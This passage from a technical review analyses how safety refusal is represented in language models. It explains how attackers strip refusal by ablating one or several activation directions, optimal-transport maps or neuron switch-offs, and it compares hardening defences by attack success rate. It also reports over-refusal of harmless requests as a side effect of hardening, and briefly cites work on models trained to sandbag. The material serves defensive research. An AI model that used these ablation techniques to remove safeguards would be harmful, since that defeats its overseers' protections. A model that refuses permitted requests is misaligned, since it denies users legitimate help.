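In Mistral and Qwen, a harmful interpretation nearly always led to refusal, while Llama usually wrote darker text with a warning. But many of the prompts asked for stories, and a dark story doesn't necessarily call for refusal. The result was clearer with the refusal heads disabled. Adding the recognition axis at up to 20 times its normal strength then made the outputs more harmful, but the refusal rate stayed at zero, so recognition could not produce refusal without the components that act on it.

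Wu and colleagues also report that the cosine between the axes rises from about −0.9 in early layers to near zero in deep ones, and they interpret the negative values as an early reflex. The method itself could produce these negative values. If disabling the heads slightly increased the early difference, from C = (3.8, 0.1) to M = (4, 0), then C − M would be (−0.2, 0.1). Its cosine with M would be −0.89, even though the heads had barely changed anything. The near-zero values in later layers are easier to reconcile with the other studies.

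In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced the step from detection to refusal through individual attention heads, using politically censored topics as well as harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, a detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16. A "gate" head at layer 17 responds to it, and later heads amplify the result towards refusal. Disabling the gate weakened five of the six later heads tested. Similar tests weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2 2B.

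Refusal depends on more than the gate. In a small test on Phi-4-mini, the model still refused all 30 prompts after Frank disabled its gate, and 18 of 30 after an intervention on 26 heads. MLPs also contribute to refusal, and *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that their contribution becomes more concentrated in late layers after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. Because refusal involves many components, hardening can strengthen the link between harmfulness and refusal in many places without changing how the model represents the request.

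Post-training also seems to build the refusal mechanism more than the understanding behind it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied public checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-3 7B. Directions representing moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them once by about 40 degrees. The final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor in the base model. Ablating the final refusal direction reduced refusal on the test prompts from 25% to zero but left moral judgement almost unchanged.

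That low cosine similarity is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts already activate the chat model's refusal direction in base models. A base model can separate prompts along that direction even if the largest difference between its own average activations for those prompts points in a different direction.

A model can represent a prompt as harmful in its middle layers and still comply. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of adaptive computation, trained a linear classifier at each layer and reached an AUROC of 0.946 for harmfulness at layer 16. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had crossed the danger threshold by layer 20 and still received a harmful answer.

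### Harmfulness in hardened models

No published study appears to have compared the harmfulness direction at the last request token before and after RR, LAT or refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT). Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They trained small neural classifiers to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the activations at each answer token in Llama-3 8B, with and without circuit breakers. The classifiers were 99.7% accurate for the undefended model and 99.9% accurate for the circuit-breaker model.

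So RR did not make harmful answers harder to detect, as its loss had suggested. But the texts came from the circuit breaker and retain sets, which RR had trained the model to treat differently, so high accuracy was almost guaranteed. The team also split the data at random by token, so tokens from one answer could appear in both the training and test sets. They read layer 20 in the circuit-breaker model and the last layer in the undefended one. On gradual, multi-turn jailbreaks, however, the classifiers labelled most of the final answer's tokens harmless in both models.

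A newer defence changes the harmfulness reading on purpose. *HARC* fine-tunes a model so that harmful prompts activate both directions. If p is the cosine between the activation at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, and q is the cosine between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction, the loss on a harmful prompt is:

max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q)

A prompt with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all from the missing refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the method penalises positive values of p and q. It applies similar terms to the answer and adds others that train refusal and preserve ordinary behaviour.

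Training made the two directions more parallel in the layers it targeted. DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of ordinary harmful requests. PAIR prompts had previously had a negative harmfulness component in Llama-3.1 8B, so training changed how the model represented their harmfulness as well as whether it refused them. CodeAttack prompts were still represented as harmless, probably because they contained almost no signal for training to amplify. The average attack success rate over four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 12.0% for circuit breakers. In Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 63.2% to 13.3%, compared with 50.9% for circuit breakers.

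*HARC* compares the defences only by their behaviour, so it does not show how circuit breakers affected either direction. It also does not test ablation. Making the directions more parallel could help an attacker who can edit the weights, because removing one direction would then remove more of the other. Harmful fine-tuning on about 160 examples broke the defence.

Models given two other kinds of training kept refusing, or kept low harm scores, after ablation, but these results don't isolate recognition either. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains models to state a user's intent before answering. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts became smaller, and ablating it did not stop the models from refusing. They may decide to refuse only after writing down the intent. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models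 against classifiers that read their activations. Abliteration changed these models' harm scores by between −0.03 and +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas it raised the standard Llama-3 8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76. But low scores alone do not show that refusal survived.

ReFAT and targeted LAT probably act mainly on the step from recognizing harm to refusing, because their losses reward refusal rather than a better representation of harm. This prediction is less certain for RR, which changes activations directly. Researchers could test it by comparing each hardened model with its undefended parent and with a control trained on the same data without the adversarial component. They would re-estimate both directions in every model, using prompts matched for subject and final punctuation, and repeat the inversion test.

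They would also need harmful requests that the models answer. Hardened models answer few plain ones, so most would have to come from jailbreaks that work on all three versions. If harmfulness scores on these prompts matched the control's but refusal survived ablation better, hardening would have changed the later step from harmfulness to refusal. If persuasion prompts that scored as harmless in the parent model now scored as harmful, hardening would have improved recognition of harm. And if an RR model lost the old harmfulness direction but still answered the inversion questions correctly, the rerouting would have moved the representation without erasing it.

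## Late 2025 to spring 2026: attacks on several directions and the circuit-breaker model

Separating harmfulness from refusal did not settle whether refusal is a single direction. Between February 2025 and February 2026, three groups revised the single-direction account. One found cones of refusal directions, another found clusters of closely related directions, and a third found different directions for different kinds of refusal. Nearly all their evidence comes from undefended models. The exception is a Mistral 7B model trained with representation rerouting (RR), the method behind circuit breakers, where removing several directions raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to about 26%.

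### Optimised directions and cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) defined a refusal direction by its effects and optimised a vector to produce them. Ablating the direction must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones, and adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely. Across seven undefended models, ablating the optimised direction worked about as well as ablating the difference in means. On Llama-3 8B, the attack success rates were 80.3% and 79.7% respectively. Ablating the optimised direction lowered that model's TruthfulQA score from 52.8 to 51.0, while ablating the difference in means lowered it to 48.7.

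The team then looked for sets of directions that all have these effects. A cone consists of every vector

v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension increased, though this happened more slowly in the larger Qwen2.5 models.

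A cone of refusal directions can be a sign of fragility rather than redundancy. Suppose harmful prompts lie at (4, 4) and the model refuses when the two coordinates add up to more than 6. Removing the horizontal component leaves (0, 4), and removing the vertical one leaves (4, 0), so either removal makes the model comply. The same is true of every direction between them. The model therefore has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions, even though refusal depends only on the sum. Having more directions whose removal disables refusal makes a model easier to attack. A defender wants several signals, any one of which is enough to sustain refusal when the others are gone.

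Wollschläger and colleagues looked for separate mechanisms by first optimising a direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either direction still weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction not change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer. Several directions came close to meeting this condition, but each new one tended to disable refusal less often than the last.

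In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily raised the ASR, and ablating four gave a higher ASR than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is moderately good evidence for more than one mechanism. The gains from combining directions are weaker evidence than the independence test, because removing more components of a single sum would also have a growing effect. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same example answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post about similar experiments, also acknowledges that geometrically distinct components may not be causally distinct.

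### Clusters of related directions

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, used the variation among harmful prompts to find several directions. A self-organising map (SOM) is a grid of points fitted to data so that each point lies in a populated region and neighbours on the grid lie near each other. The team fitted a 16-point map to the activations from 4,000 harmful prompts, then subtracted the harmless mean from each point to get 16 candidate directions. A single-point map would give approximately the ordinary difference in means.

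The earlier example of a distributed refusal signal shows why this might help. Its two groups of harmful prompts were at (4, 2) and (4, −2), and its harmless prompts were at the origin. Ablating the difference in means left each harmful group 2 away from the harmless prompts. A map with one point per group would give the directions (4, 2) and (4, −2), which have a cosine of 0.6, so they are related but not parallel. Removing the plane they span leaves no difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

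In the undefended models, most of the 16 directions were moderately or strongly aligned with each other and with the difference in means. It is less clear what the clusters represent. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* suggests that they could correspond to kinds of harm, such as weapons or self-harm. Piras and colleagues found evidence against this, at least for broad categories. They grouped the prompts by the data set's four main categories and calculated a silhouette score, which is negative when points tend to lie closer to another group than to their own. The score was −0.168, compared with 0.408 for four groups found by a map. The negative score is more informative because a map is designed to find compact groups.

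### Directions for different kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues sorted prompts into eleven categories by the reason for declining them. Some categories involve harm, while others cover requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while the directions for incomplete requests and for an over-refusal test had one of −0.06. Repeated estimates of the direction for a single category had average cosine similarities above 0.95, so sampling error does not explain the differences between categories.

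The finding that all eleven directions steer the model in much the same way depends partly on the steering strength. At the strength used for the main comparison, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the prompts it should decline and 93 to 100% of those it should answer, which left little room for the directions to differ. At a weaker setting, it refused 91 to 99% of the prompts it should decline but 38 to 82% of those it should answer, depending on the direction. The directions also changed how the model refused. When Gemma was steered along the direction for unsupported requests, all the refusals in a small sample cited the model's limitations.

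Ablation separated the categories more sharply. Ablating a direction estimated from a single category removed between 0 and 14% of Gemma's refusals on a test set covering all eleven categories. Ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of categories removed 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama-3 8B and 87.1% in Qwen 7B. Joad and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a shared core.

The appendix weakens that interpretation. The three high figures match the best results from several ways of choosing prompts, and the one for Qwen matches a curated set drawn from a single data set. Over five random mixtures, the averages were 45.8%, 37.9% and 35.0%. In Gemma, directions from two sets of prompts in that same data set removed 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals. A direction may therefore fail on other categories because it is a poor estimate of a shared mechanism, so its failure does not prove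 that each category has its own mechanism.

### Whether the directions should be orthogonal

Wollschläger and colleagues required the directions that define a cone to be perpendicular, so that the optimisation would not keep finding the same one. Piras and colleagues object that this may discard meaningful directions that are similar to each other.

Part of the disagreement is about coordinates. The vectors (4, 2) and (4, −2) span the same plane as the horizontal and vertical axes, so an attack that removes the whole plane has the same effect whichever pair describes it. The angle between the vectors matters when an attack removes them one after another, as Piras and colleagues did, because the second removal can restore part of what the first removed. In the example, one pass moves the first group to the origin but leaves the second about 2.1 from it. Repeating the pass at every layer shrinks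 that distance.

The larger disagreement is about what the directions are. Wollschläger and colleagues describe separate mechanisms, Piras and colleagues describe facets of one continuous region, and Joad and colleagues describe one control that also affects the style of refusal. These accounts are hard to compare because each group tested something different. Piras and colleagues did not test whether their directions affect each other in later layers. They also compared ablating up to seven of their own directions with ablating a single optimised one. Their reason was that Wollschläger and colleagues had ablated directions only individually, but that earlier work had ablated several together in Gemma 2 2B. Because the comparison used unequal numbers of directions, it can't show that related directions work better than the same number of perpendicular ones.

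### Matching whole distributions

Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, moved the entire cloud of harmful activations onto the harmless one. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the best map is

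T(x) = μ₂ + A(x − μ₁), where A is the positive symmetric matrix for which AΣ₁A = Σ₂.

The covariance describes how widely activations spread in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. For a one-dimensional example, suppose activations have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on harmful prompts, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on harmless ones. Then A is 1/2, and harmful-prompt activations at 2 and 6 move to −1 and 1. Shifting only the mean would move them to −2 and 2, and ablation would move both to 0.

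When only the means match, harmful prompts can still be distinguishable because they are more spread out. Matching the covariances removes that difference too, but the two distributions could still have different shapes, which a nonlinear network might detect.

On six undefended models, the stronger version of this attack reached ASRs of 75.9 to 83.8%, compared with 46.5 to 79.5% for single-direction ablation. But multi-dimensional structure may explain little of this advantage. On Llama-2 13B, a version restricted to one direction of variation reached 81.1%, compared with 82.4% for two. The published formula also replaces all variation outside the chosen directions with the harmless average, so it changes much more than the covariance. Nanfack and colleagues did not test any hardened models, and they list latent adversarial training among the defences still to be examined.

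### The rerouted Mistral model

Piras and colleagues included a hardened model, the Mistral 7B model that Zou and colleagues trained with RR. The table gives ASRs in percent on 159 HarmBench requests, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. The last column shows the best result from removing between two and seven related directions.

| Model | No ablation | Difference in means | One optimised direction | Several related directions |
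|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.25 | 59.11 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0 | 15.09 | 32.07 | 88.05 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.40 | 81.13 | 83.01 | 88.05 |
| Qwen 14B | 45.62 | 74.84 | 45.91 | 91.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.50 | 88.05 | 89.30 | 93.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.12 | 77.98 | 76.10 | 95.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.18 | 38.93 | 91.82 | 96.27 |
| Mistral 7B with RR | 0.0 | 5.03 | 1.25 | 25.79 |

Some of the single-direction results look too low. Wollschläger and colleagues measured 79.7% for the difference in means on Llama-3 8B, more than five times the figure here. Arditi and colleagues reported 22.6% for Llama-2 7B, which Piras and colleagues say they could not reproduce. The studies used different system prompts, requests and judges. Piras and colleagues also read the direction only at the last token, while Arditi and colleagues compared all the template tokens. Piras and colleagues searched much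 more widely for good combinations of directions than for a good single direction. Their results therefore overstate how much of the improvement comes from using several directions, and a better single direction might also have been more effective against the rerouted model.

The rerouted model's ASR did not keep rising as the team removed more directions:

| Directions removed | ASR (%) | Requests fulfilled, out of 159 | Spread of harmful activations |
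|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0 | 17.11 |
| 2 | 16.35 | 26 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 20.12 | 32 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 20.75 | 33 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 25.79 | 41 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 20.75 | 33 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 18.25 | 29 | 0.73 |

The drop after five directions may be chance. With 159 requests, the standard error of the highest rate is about 3.5 percentage points, and picking the best of six results biases that rate slightly upward. The team also chose each combination separately, so the seven directions are not the same five plus two more. Removing more directions may also have damaged the model's ability to write a usable answer.

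Piras and colleagues conclude that their attack can partly reverse RR. "Partly" is accurate, because even the best combination failed on 118 of the 159 requests. Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack had already been more successful against RR-trained Mistral, reaching 57.2% with one response per request. The new finding is that using the same set of linear removals for every prompt can get past some of the model's protection.

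None of the undefended models is Mistral, so the comparison with them needs care. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the original Mistral 7B fulfilled 57.8% of harmful requests without any attack. Running the same attack on that model would have shown how much of the remaining resistance comes from RR and how much from the way the attack works on Mistral.

The last column of the second table shows the average distance of harmful prompts' activations from their own mean. Removing two directions reduced this distance by 91% in the rerouted model, compared with 16 to 55% in the undefended ones. Activations for harmful prompts in the rerouted model therefore seem to vary mostly along very few directions. RR could produce this pattern by making the rerouted activations much longer. If those activations masked a smaller refusal signal, that would help explain why removing one direction achieved so little.

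This explanation is tentative. The pattern can't be attributed to RR without a comparison to the original Mistral, and Piras and colleagues don't make clear whether they calculated the spread in the full activation space or only in the three dimensions they plotted. They also report a correlation of −0.94 between the spread and the ASR in this model, but most of that correlation comes from the point without ablation. Among the six attacked versions, the correlation is only about −0.42, and the version with the smallest spread has the second-lowest ASR. Activations are an unreliable guide to behaviour in other settings too. Bailey and colleagues showed that an attacker can reshape them to escape detectors without changing the model's behaviour.

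### Refusal or broken output

The 118 failures could be refusals or broken text, since HarmBench's classifier counts both as failures.

Broken text is a serious possibility here. The original Mistral refused fewer than half of the harmful requests, so much of the rerouted model's protection probably comes from representation rerouting (RR), which ablating refusal directions may not affect. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which studies models trained to hide their abilities, similarly found that RR corrupts the output without erasing the underlying ability.

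The 41 successes are also uncertain, because a judge can count poor text as a success. Piras and colleagues print part of one response from the attacked Mistral model. It is mostly grammatical but repetitive, and it restates the task more than it carries it out. They report no measure of coherence and no results on harmless prompts for any of the attacked models.

Other experiments show that the attack success rate (ASR) can be high even when the model doesn't really comply. When Nanfack and colleagues applied their map late in Llama-2 13B, the model produced heavily repetitive text that still had a high ASR. On the same model, a more complex version of the map removed refusal phrases from every response but raised perplexity on ordinary text from 8.0 to 45.1. Llama Guard 2 still judged 76.1% of the attacks successful.

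Reblitz-Richardson avoided this error by excluding incoherent responses. In GPT-OSS-20B, an undefended reasoning model, ablating one direction removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Ablating the usual direction at the end of the prompt produced coherent changes in only 4% of cases. A model can therefore resist single-direction ablation without any hardening, and counting missing refusals alone would have hidden this resistance.

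Kwon sets a suitable standard for a successful attack, which must turn refusals into coherent compliance without comparable damage to answers on harmless prompts. Applying this standard to the rerouted Mistral model would mean sorting its responses to harmful and harmless requests into refusals, coherent answers and broken text, before and after ablation. If ablation replaced refusals with broken text, the directions would control refusal while rerouting continued to block the answers. If coherent refusals remained, the model would have some other way to refuse. Brugere and colleagues later measured both harm and refusal in RR models they had retrained themselves.

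## 2025 and 2026: training refusal to rest on several independent directions

ReFAT trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction, but does not control what refusal depends on instead. DeepRefusal, published in September 2025, removes one fixed direction at random places in the network. Fail-closed alignment, published in February 2026, removes a growing set of directions, so the model has to learn a new way to refuse in every round.

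### DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* introduced DeepRefusal. The method begins with Arditi and colleagues' search, which selects one direction r in the undefended model, and keeps r fixed throughout training. For each batch, it picks every layer with probability p, and every token within a picked layer with probability p again:

x' = x − c m r(r·x)

Here c is 1 for a picked layer, m is 1 for a picked token, and both are otherwise 0. With p = 0.5, the method removes the direction at a given layer and token a quarter of the time. It makes these choices separately for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. An attacker removes the direction everywhere, which almost never happens in training, so the model needs some generalisation to withstand the attack.

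Some of DeepRefusal's training examples also supply the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to switch to a refusal. The training set has 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

| Model and training | Undefended model's direction removed | Re-estimated direction removed | Opening of the answer supplied |
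|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, undefended | 92.5 | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| Refusal training with openings | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| LAT | 87.5 | 91.0 | 0.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 48.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 7B, undefended | 90.4 | 90.4 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training with openings | 16.3 | 80.6 | 0.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.9 | 66.0 | 5.4 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
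| Gemma 7B, undefended | 78.9 | 78.9 | 17.5 |
| Refusal training with openings | 76.6 | 77.4 | 0.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 27.8 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first two columns test causally whether the refusal direction has persisted or moved. In Llama-3 with latent adversarial training (LAT), either the old or the new direction disables refusal, so the direction has persisted. In Llama-2 with ordinary refusal training, the old direction mostly no longer disables refusal but the new one does so well, so the direction has moved. DeepRefusal's Llama-2 shows a weaker version of this movement. A defender who tried only the old direction would have recorded an ASR of zero instead of 36.9%.

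Llama-3 with circuit breakers shows the masking pattern that large rerouted activations could cause. Attacks using the old direction succeed on 48.0% of requests, while those using the re-estimated direction succeed on 1.2%. But Llama-2 shows the opposite pattern, and some of the low success rates may be due to the models producing gibberish.

Varying p on Llama-3 shows how refusal changes as the training gets harsher:

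| p | Undefended model's direction removed | Re-estimated direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At p = 0.3, refusal has largely moved to another direction that an attacker can find just as easily. p must reach 0.5 before refusal also persists when the re-estimated direction is removed, and over-refusal rises quickly from there.

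Two variants of DeepRefusal that resemble ReFAT more closely failed to withstand removal of the re-estimated direction. This attack succeeded on 77.4% of requests against the variant with a separate direction for each layer, and on 75.8% against the variant with directions recomputed during training. The recomputed variant also lost its protection against supplied openings, which succeeded 76.2% of the time, so something more general may have gone wrong in that run.

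DeepRefusal hardly changed Llama-3's general knowledge score but lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94. DeepRefusal's resistance to jailbreaks varied by model, with CodeAttack succeeding on 0.2% of requests against Llama-3 and 73.5% against Mistral 7B.

### Several directions are not necessarily independent

In engineering, a fail-closed safety system defaults to denial when part of it breaks. Coalson and Hong call ordinary chat models fail-open because the models have several refusal directions but comply when one is removed. They propose refusal that rests on several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own.

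Having several directions does not guarantee this. In the earlier example of a cone, harmful prompts lay at (4, 4) and the model refused when the coordinates added up to more than 6, so removing either coordinate made it comply. A second model that refuses when either coordinate exceeds 2 would still refuse after either removal. Adding 8 along either axis makes both models refuse a harmless prompt at (0, 0). An experiment that only adds directions would therefore find two refusal directions in each model.

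A defender needs refusal to be redundant, so that it survives when some of its mechanisms are removed. Independent directions do not guarantee this. Directions are linearly independent if none is a linear combination of the others, so even the nearly parallel (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) qualify. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that met a stricter condition, representational independence, but ablating a single direction that came close to meeting it could still make their undefended models comply.

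### Training in rounds

Fail-closed alignment tries to build redundancy by repeating three steps.

First, it looks for a refusal direction in the current model, starting from the difference in means and optimising it with Wollschläger and colleagues' method. The new direction must be linearly independent of the earlier ones, but the threshold is so low that it excludes little more than exact combinations of them.

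Next, it builds an operation that removes every direction found so far. If r₁ to r_k are those directions, the method calculates perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space and makes them the columns of a matrix Q. For an activation h, the operation is:

h' = h − QQᵀh

The product QQᵀh is the part of h that lies in the span of the directions. Subtracting it from h removes all of the directions at once, even if they are not perpendicular. With only one direction, this is ordinary ablation.

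Finally, it trains the model to refuse harmful requests while this operation runs at every layer and token. On harmless requests, it leaves the activations alone and penalises any departure from the original model's output probabilities:

loss = −log P(refusal, span removed) + λ × (divergence from the original model on harmless requests)

Coalson and Hong set λ to 1. They used 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, and for most models, every target answer was one the model itself had generated before training. After ten rounds, they kept the version with the lowest ASR on a small validation set.

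The method has to remove the old directions along with the new one, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model refuses whenever any of three coordinates exceeds 2, with harmless prompts at the origin and harmful prompts at (4, 0, 0). The first round removes the first coordinate, which leaves nothing to trigger refusal. The model then learns to use the second coordinate as well, and harmful prompts move to (4, 4, 0).

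The second round finds the second coordinate. If training removes only this newest direction, the activation becomes (4, 0, 0). The model can still refuse using its original direction, so the loss is already low and training adds no new direction. An attacker who removes both directions leaves (0, 0, 0), and the model complies. If training instead removes the span of both, the model has to learn a third direction, perhaps by moving harmful prompts to (4, 4, 4). The same attack then leaves (0, 0, 4), and the model still refuses.

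### Ten directions removed from Llama-3

Coalson and Hong trained a second Llama-3 8B in the same way, except that each round removed only the newest direction. They then removed, one after another, the directions that each model had accumulated during training.

With all ten directions removed, the fail-closed model's ASR had risen from 0% to 1%, while the other model's had climbed steadily to 97%. Yet both models had several directions that could cause refusal: in each, adding any one of five directions lowered compliance with harmless requests below 80%. The models differed only when directions were removed, as in the two-model example above.

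This is strong evidence that removing the whole span matters, but weaker evidence of ten separate safeguards. The tenth round trains the model to refuse with these ten directions missing. If the tested version came from that round, the 1% mainly shows that the training worked on new prompts. In that case, refusal must depend on something outside the ten directions, so the result does not show that any of them could sustain refusal alone. To test that, researchers would have to remove the other nine directions and whatever the last round added.

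The loss in fail-closed alignment does not require the model to keep its earlier refusal mechanisms. The method never trains on harmful requests with intact activations, whereas ReFAT leaves the refusal direction intact in half of its steps. A model could therefore meet the training objective in the last round by relying on one new refusal direction while the older ones weaken.

The measurements suggest that not all of the signals faded. In the finished Llama-3, the first five directions had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with activations on harmful prompts, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. The sixth to tenth directions hardly activated. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for linear directions would miss.

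A simpler possible explanation for the inactive late directions is that the search has stopped working. It looks for one direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model. Once the model encodes refusal redundantly, there may be no such direction, but the search will still return its best candidate. This could happen whether the remaining mechanism is nonlinear or spread over many linear signals.

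### Removing a single direction from the finished models

In a separate experiment that is closer to what an attacker would do, Coalson and Hong ablated either the difference in means or one optimised direction in models trained in five different ways. They imply, but do not state, that they recomputed both directions for each trained model. They left out ReFAT because they could not reliably reproduce its results. Each cell shows the ASR in percent, first for the difference in means and then for the optimised direction.

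| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 66.5, 63.5 | 92.0, 93.0 | 91.0, 93.0 | 60.0, 44.0 | 75.4 |
| Refusal training with openings | 1.0, 6.5 | 2.0, 16.0 | 1.5, 4.5 | 42.5, 22.5 | 12.1 |
| Embedding-space training | 0.0, 3.5 | 0.0, 13.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.0, 25.0 | 5.5 |
| LAT | 7.0, 3.0 | 51.5, 23.5 | 56.5, 37.0 | 0.0, 0.5 | 22.4 |
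| DeepRefusal | 1.0, 2.5 | 16.0, 37.5 | 0.0, 22.0 | 9.0, 6.5 | 11.8 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.5, 0.0 | 0.0, 17.0 | 0.0, 1.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 2.5 |

Fail-closed alignment has the lowest average, and in three of the four models neither direction had much effect. If training had only moved refusal to a new direction, optimisation should have found it. The exception is Llama-3, where a single optimised direction still succeeds on 17.0% of requests, about the same as for embedding-space training and refusal training. Llama-3 withstood the removal of ten training directions, but it is the most vulnerable of the four models to a single direction optimised later.

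DeepRefusal does much worse on Llama-3 here, with ASRs of 16.0% and 37.5%, than in its own paper, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which reports 0.2%. That paper also tested two directions built with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, and both had an ASR of 0.0%. It does not say whether it optimised them on the hardened model. The two sets of results would be easier to reconcile if the directions came from the undefended model.

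The results of refusal training with openings differ even more between the papers. Ablating the difference in means succeeds on 77.7% of requests against Llama-3 in *Beyond Surface Alignment* and on 2.0% in Coalson and Hong's tests. Over-refusal may explain part of the gap. Coalson and Hong's version answered only 26% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, and their embedding-space version answered 18%. A model that refuses so broadly may rely little on the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, in which case removing that distinction would change little. The fail-closed Llama-3 answered 92%, so its resistance to ablating the difference in means is better evidence of selective refusal. However, ASR alone does not measure how many of the failed attacks ended in coherent refusals.

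In another experiment, which did not use the training directions, Coalson and Hong switched off neurons that were important on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Three of the four undefended models reached an ASR of at least 85% with less than an 8% drop in general accuracy. The hardened models' accuracy dropped about 19% before their ASR first passed 85%. This supports redundancy, although the ASR depended only on how answers began.

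### Jailbreaks, over-refusal and general ability

Across six jailbreaks and five models, including Qwen2.5 14B, fail-closed alignment had an average attack success rate of 1.6%. The other methods ranged from 2.1% for LAT to 11.1% for refusal training. The difference from LAT is not statistically significant, so the stronger argument for fail-closed alignment is how much ordinary behaviour it preserves.

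| Average over five models | Undefended | Fail-closed alignment | Other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless requests | 95.4% | 88.5% | 70.5–77.8% |
| General accuracy | 63.4% | 62.9% | 55.4–62.8% |
| MT-Bench | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.9–5.9 |

The compliance figure averages XSTest with everyday Alpaca requests, which almost every model answers. On XSTest alone, compliance fell from 72% to 46% in Llama-2 and from 100% to 76% in Gemma-2 9B. In a later test on Granite 4.1 8B, DeepRefusal had a lower average ASR than the fail-closed model, 0.7% against 1.9%, but it answered 38% of the XSTest requests, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

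Fail-closed training was weakest on Gemma-2 9B under FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its word order. The attack succeeded on 82.0% of requests before training and 21.5% after. LAT and DeepRefusal both reduced the success rate to zero. Against the larger Qwen model, the attack succeeded on only 3.0% of requests after fail-closed training, even though Coalson and Hong suggest that larger models are better at decoding the disguise.

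The same Gemma model had an ASR of zero when either single direction was removed, so FlipAttack can't work by removing just one of them. It might suppress several signals together, or prevent the model from recognising the request as harmful. Redundant refusal directions would not help if they all depended on that recognition. Measurements on Llama-3 give some reason to suspect a shared cause, because jailbreaks lowered all five active directions at once, by 10 to 58%, though never enough to eliminate them all.

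Coalson and Hong traced how FlipAttack works in Gemma-2 9B with ordinary refusal training, where it still succeeded on 82.0% of requests. The attack reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that component while the model answered lowered the attack success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80.0%. Running the same experiment on the fail-closed model would show whether its remaining failures also come from suppressed refusal or begin earlier.

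Redundant directions also did not protect Llama-3 once a harmful answer had begun. When the attacker supplied the opening, the fail-closed model continued harmfully on 83.5 to 87.5% of requests. DeepRefusal without its compliant openings similarly had an ASR of 83.7% for supplied openings, but 0.0% for ablation. Models seem to need separate training to keep refusing after losing a direction and to recover from a harmful opening.

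### The attacker who has not been tested

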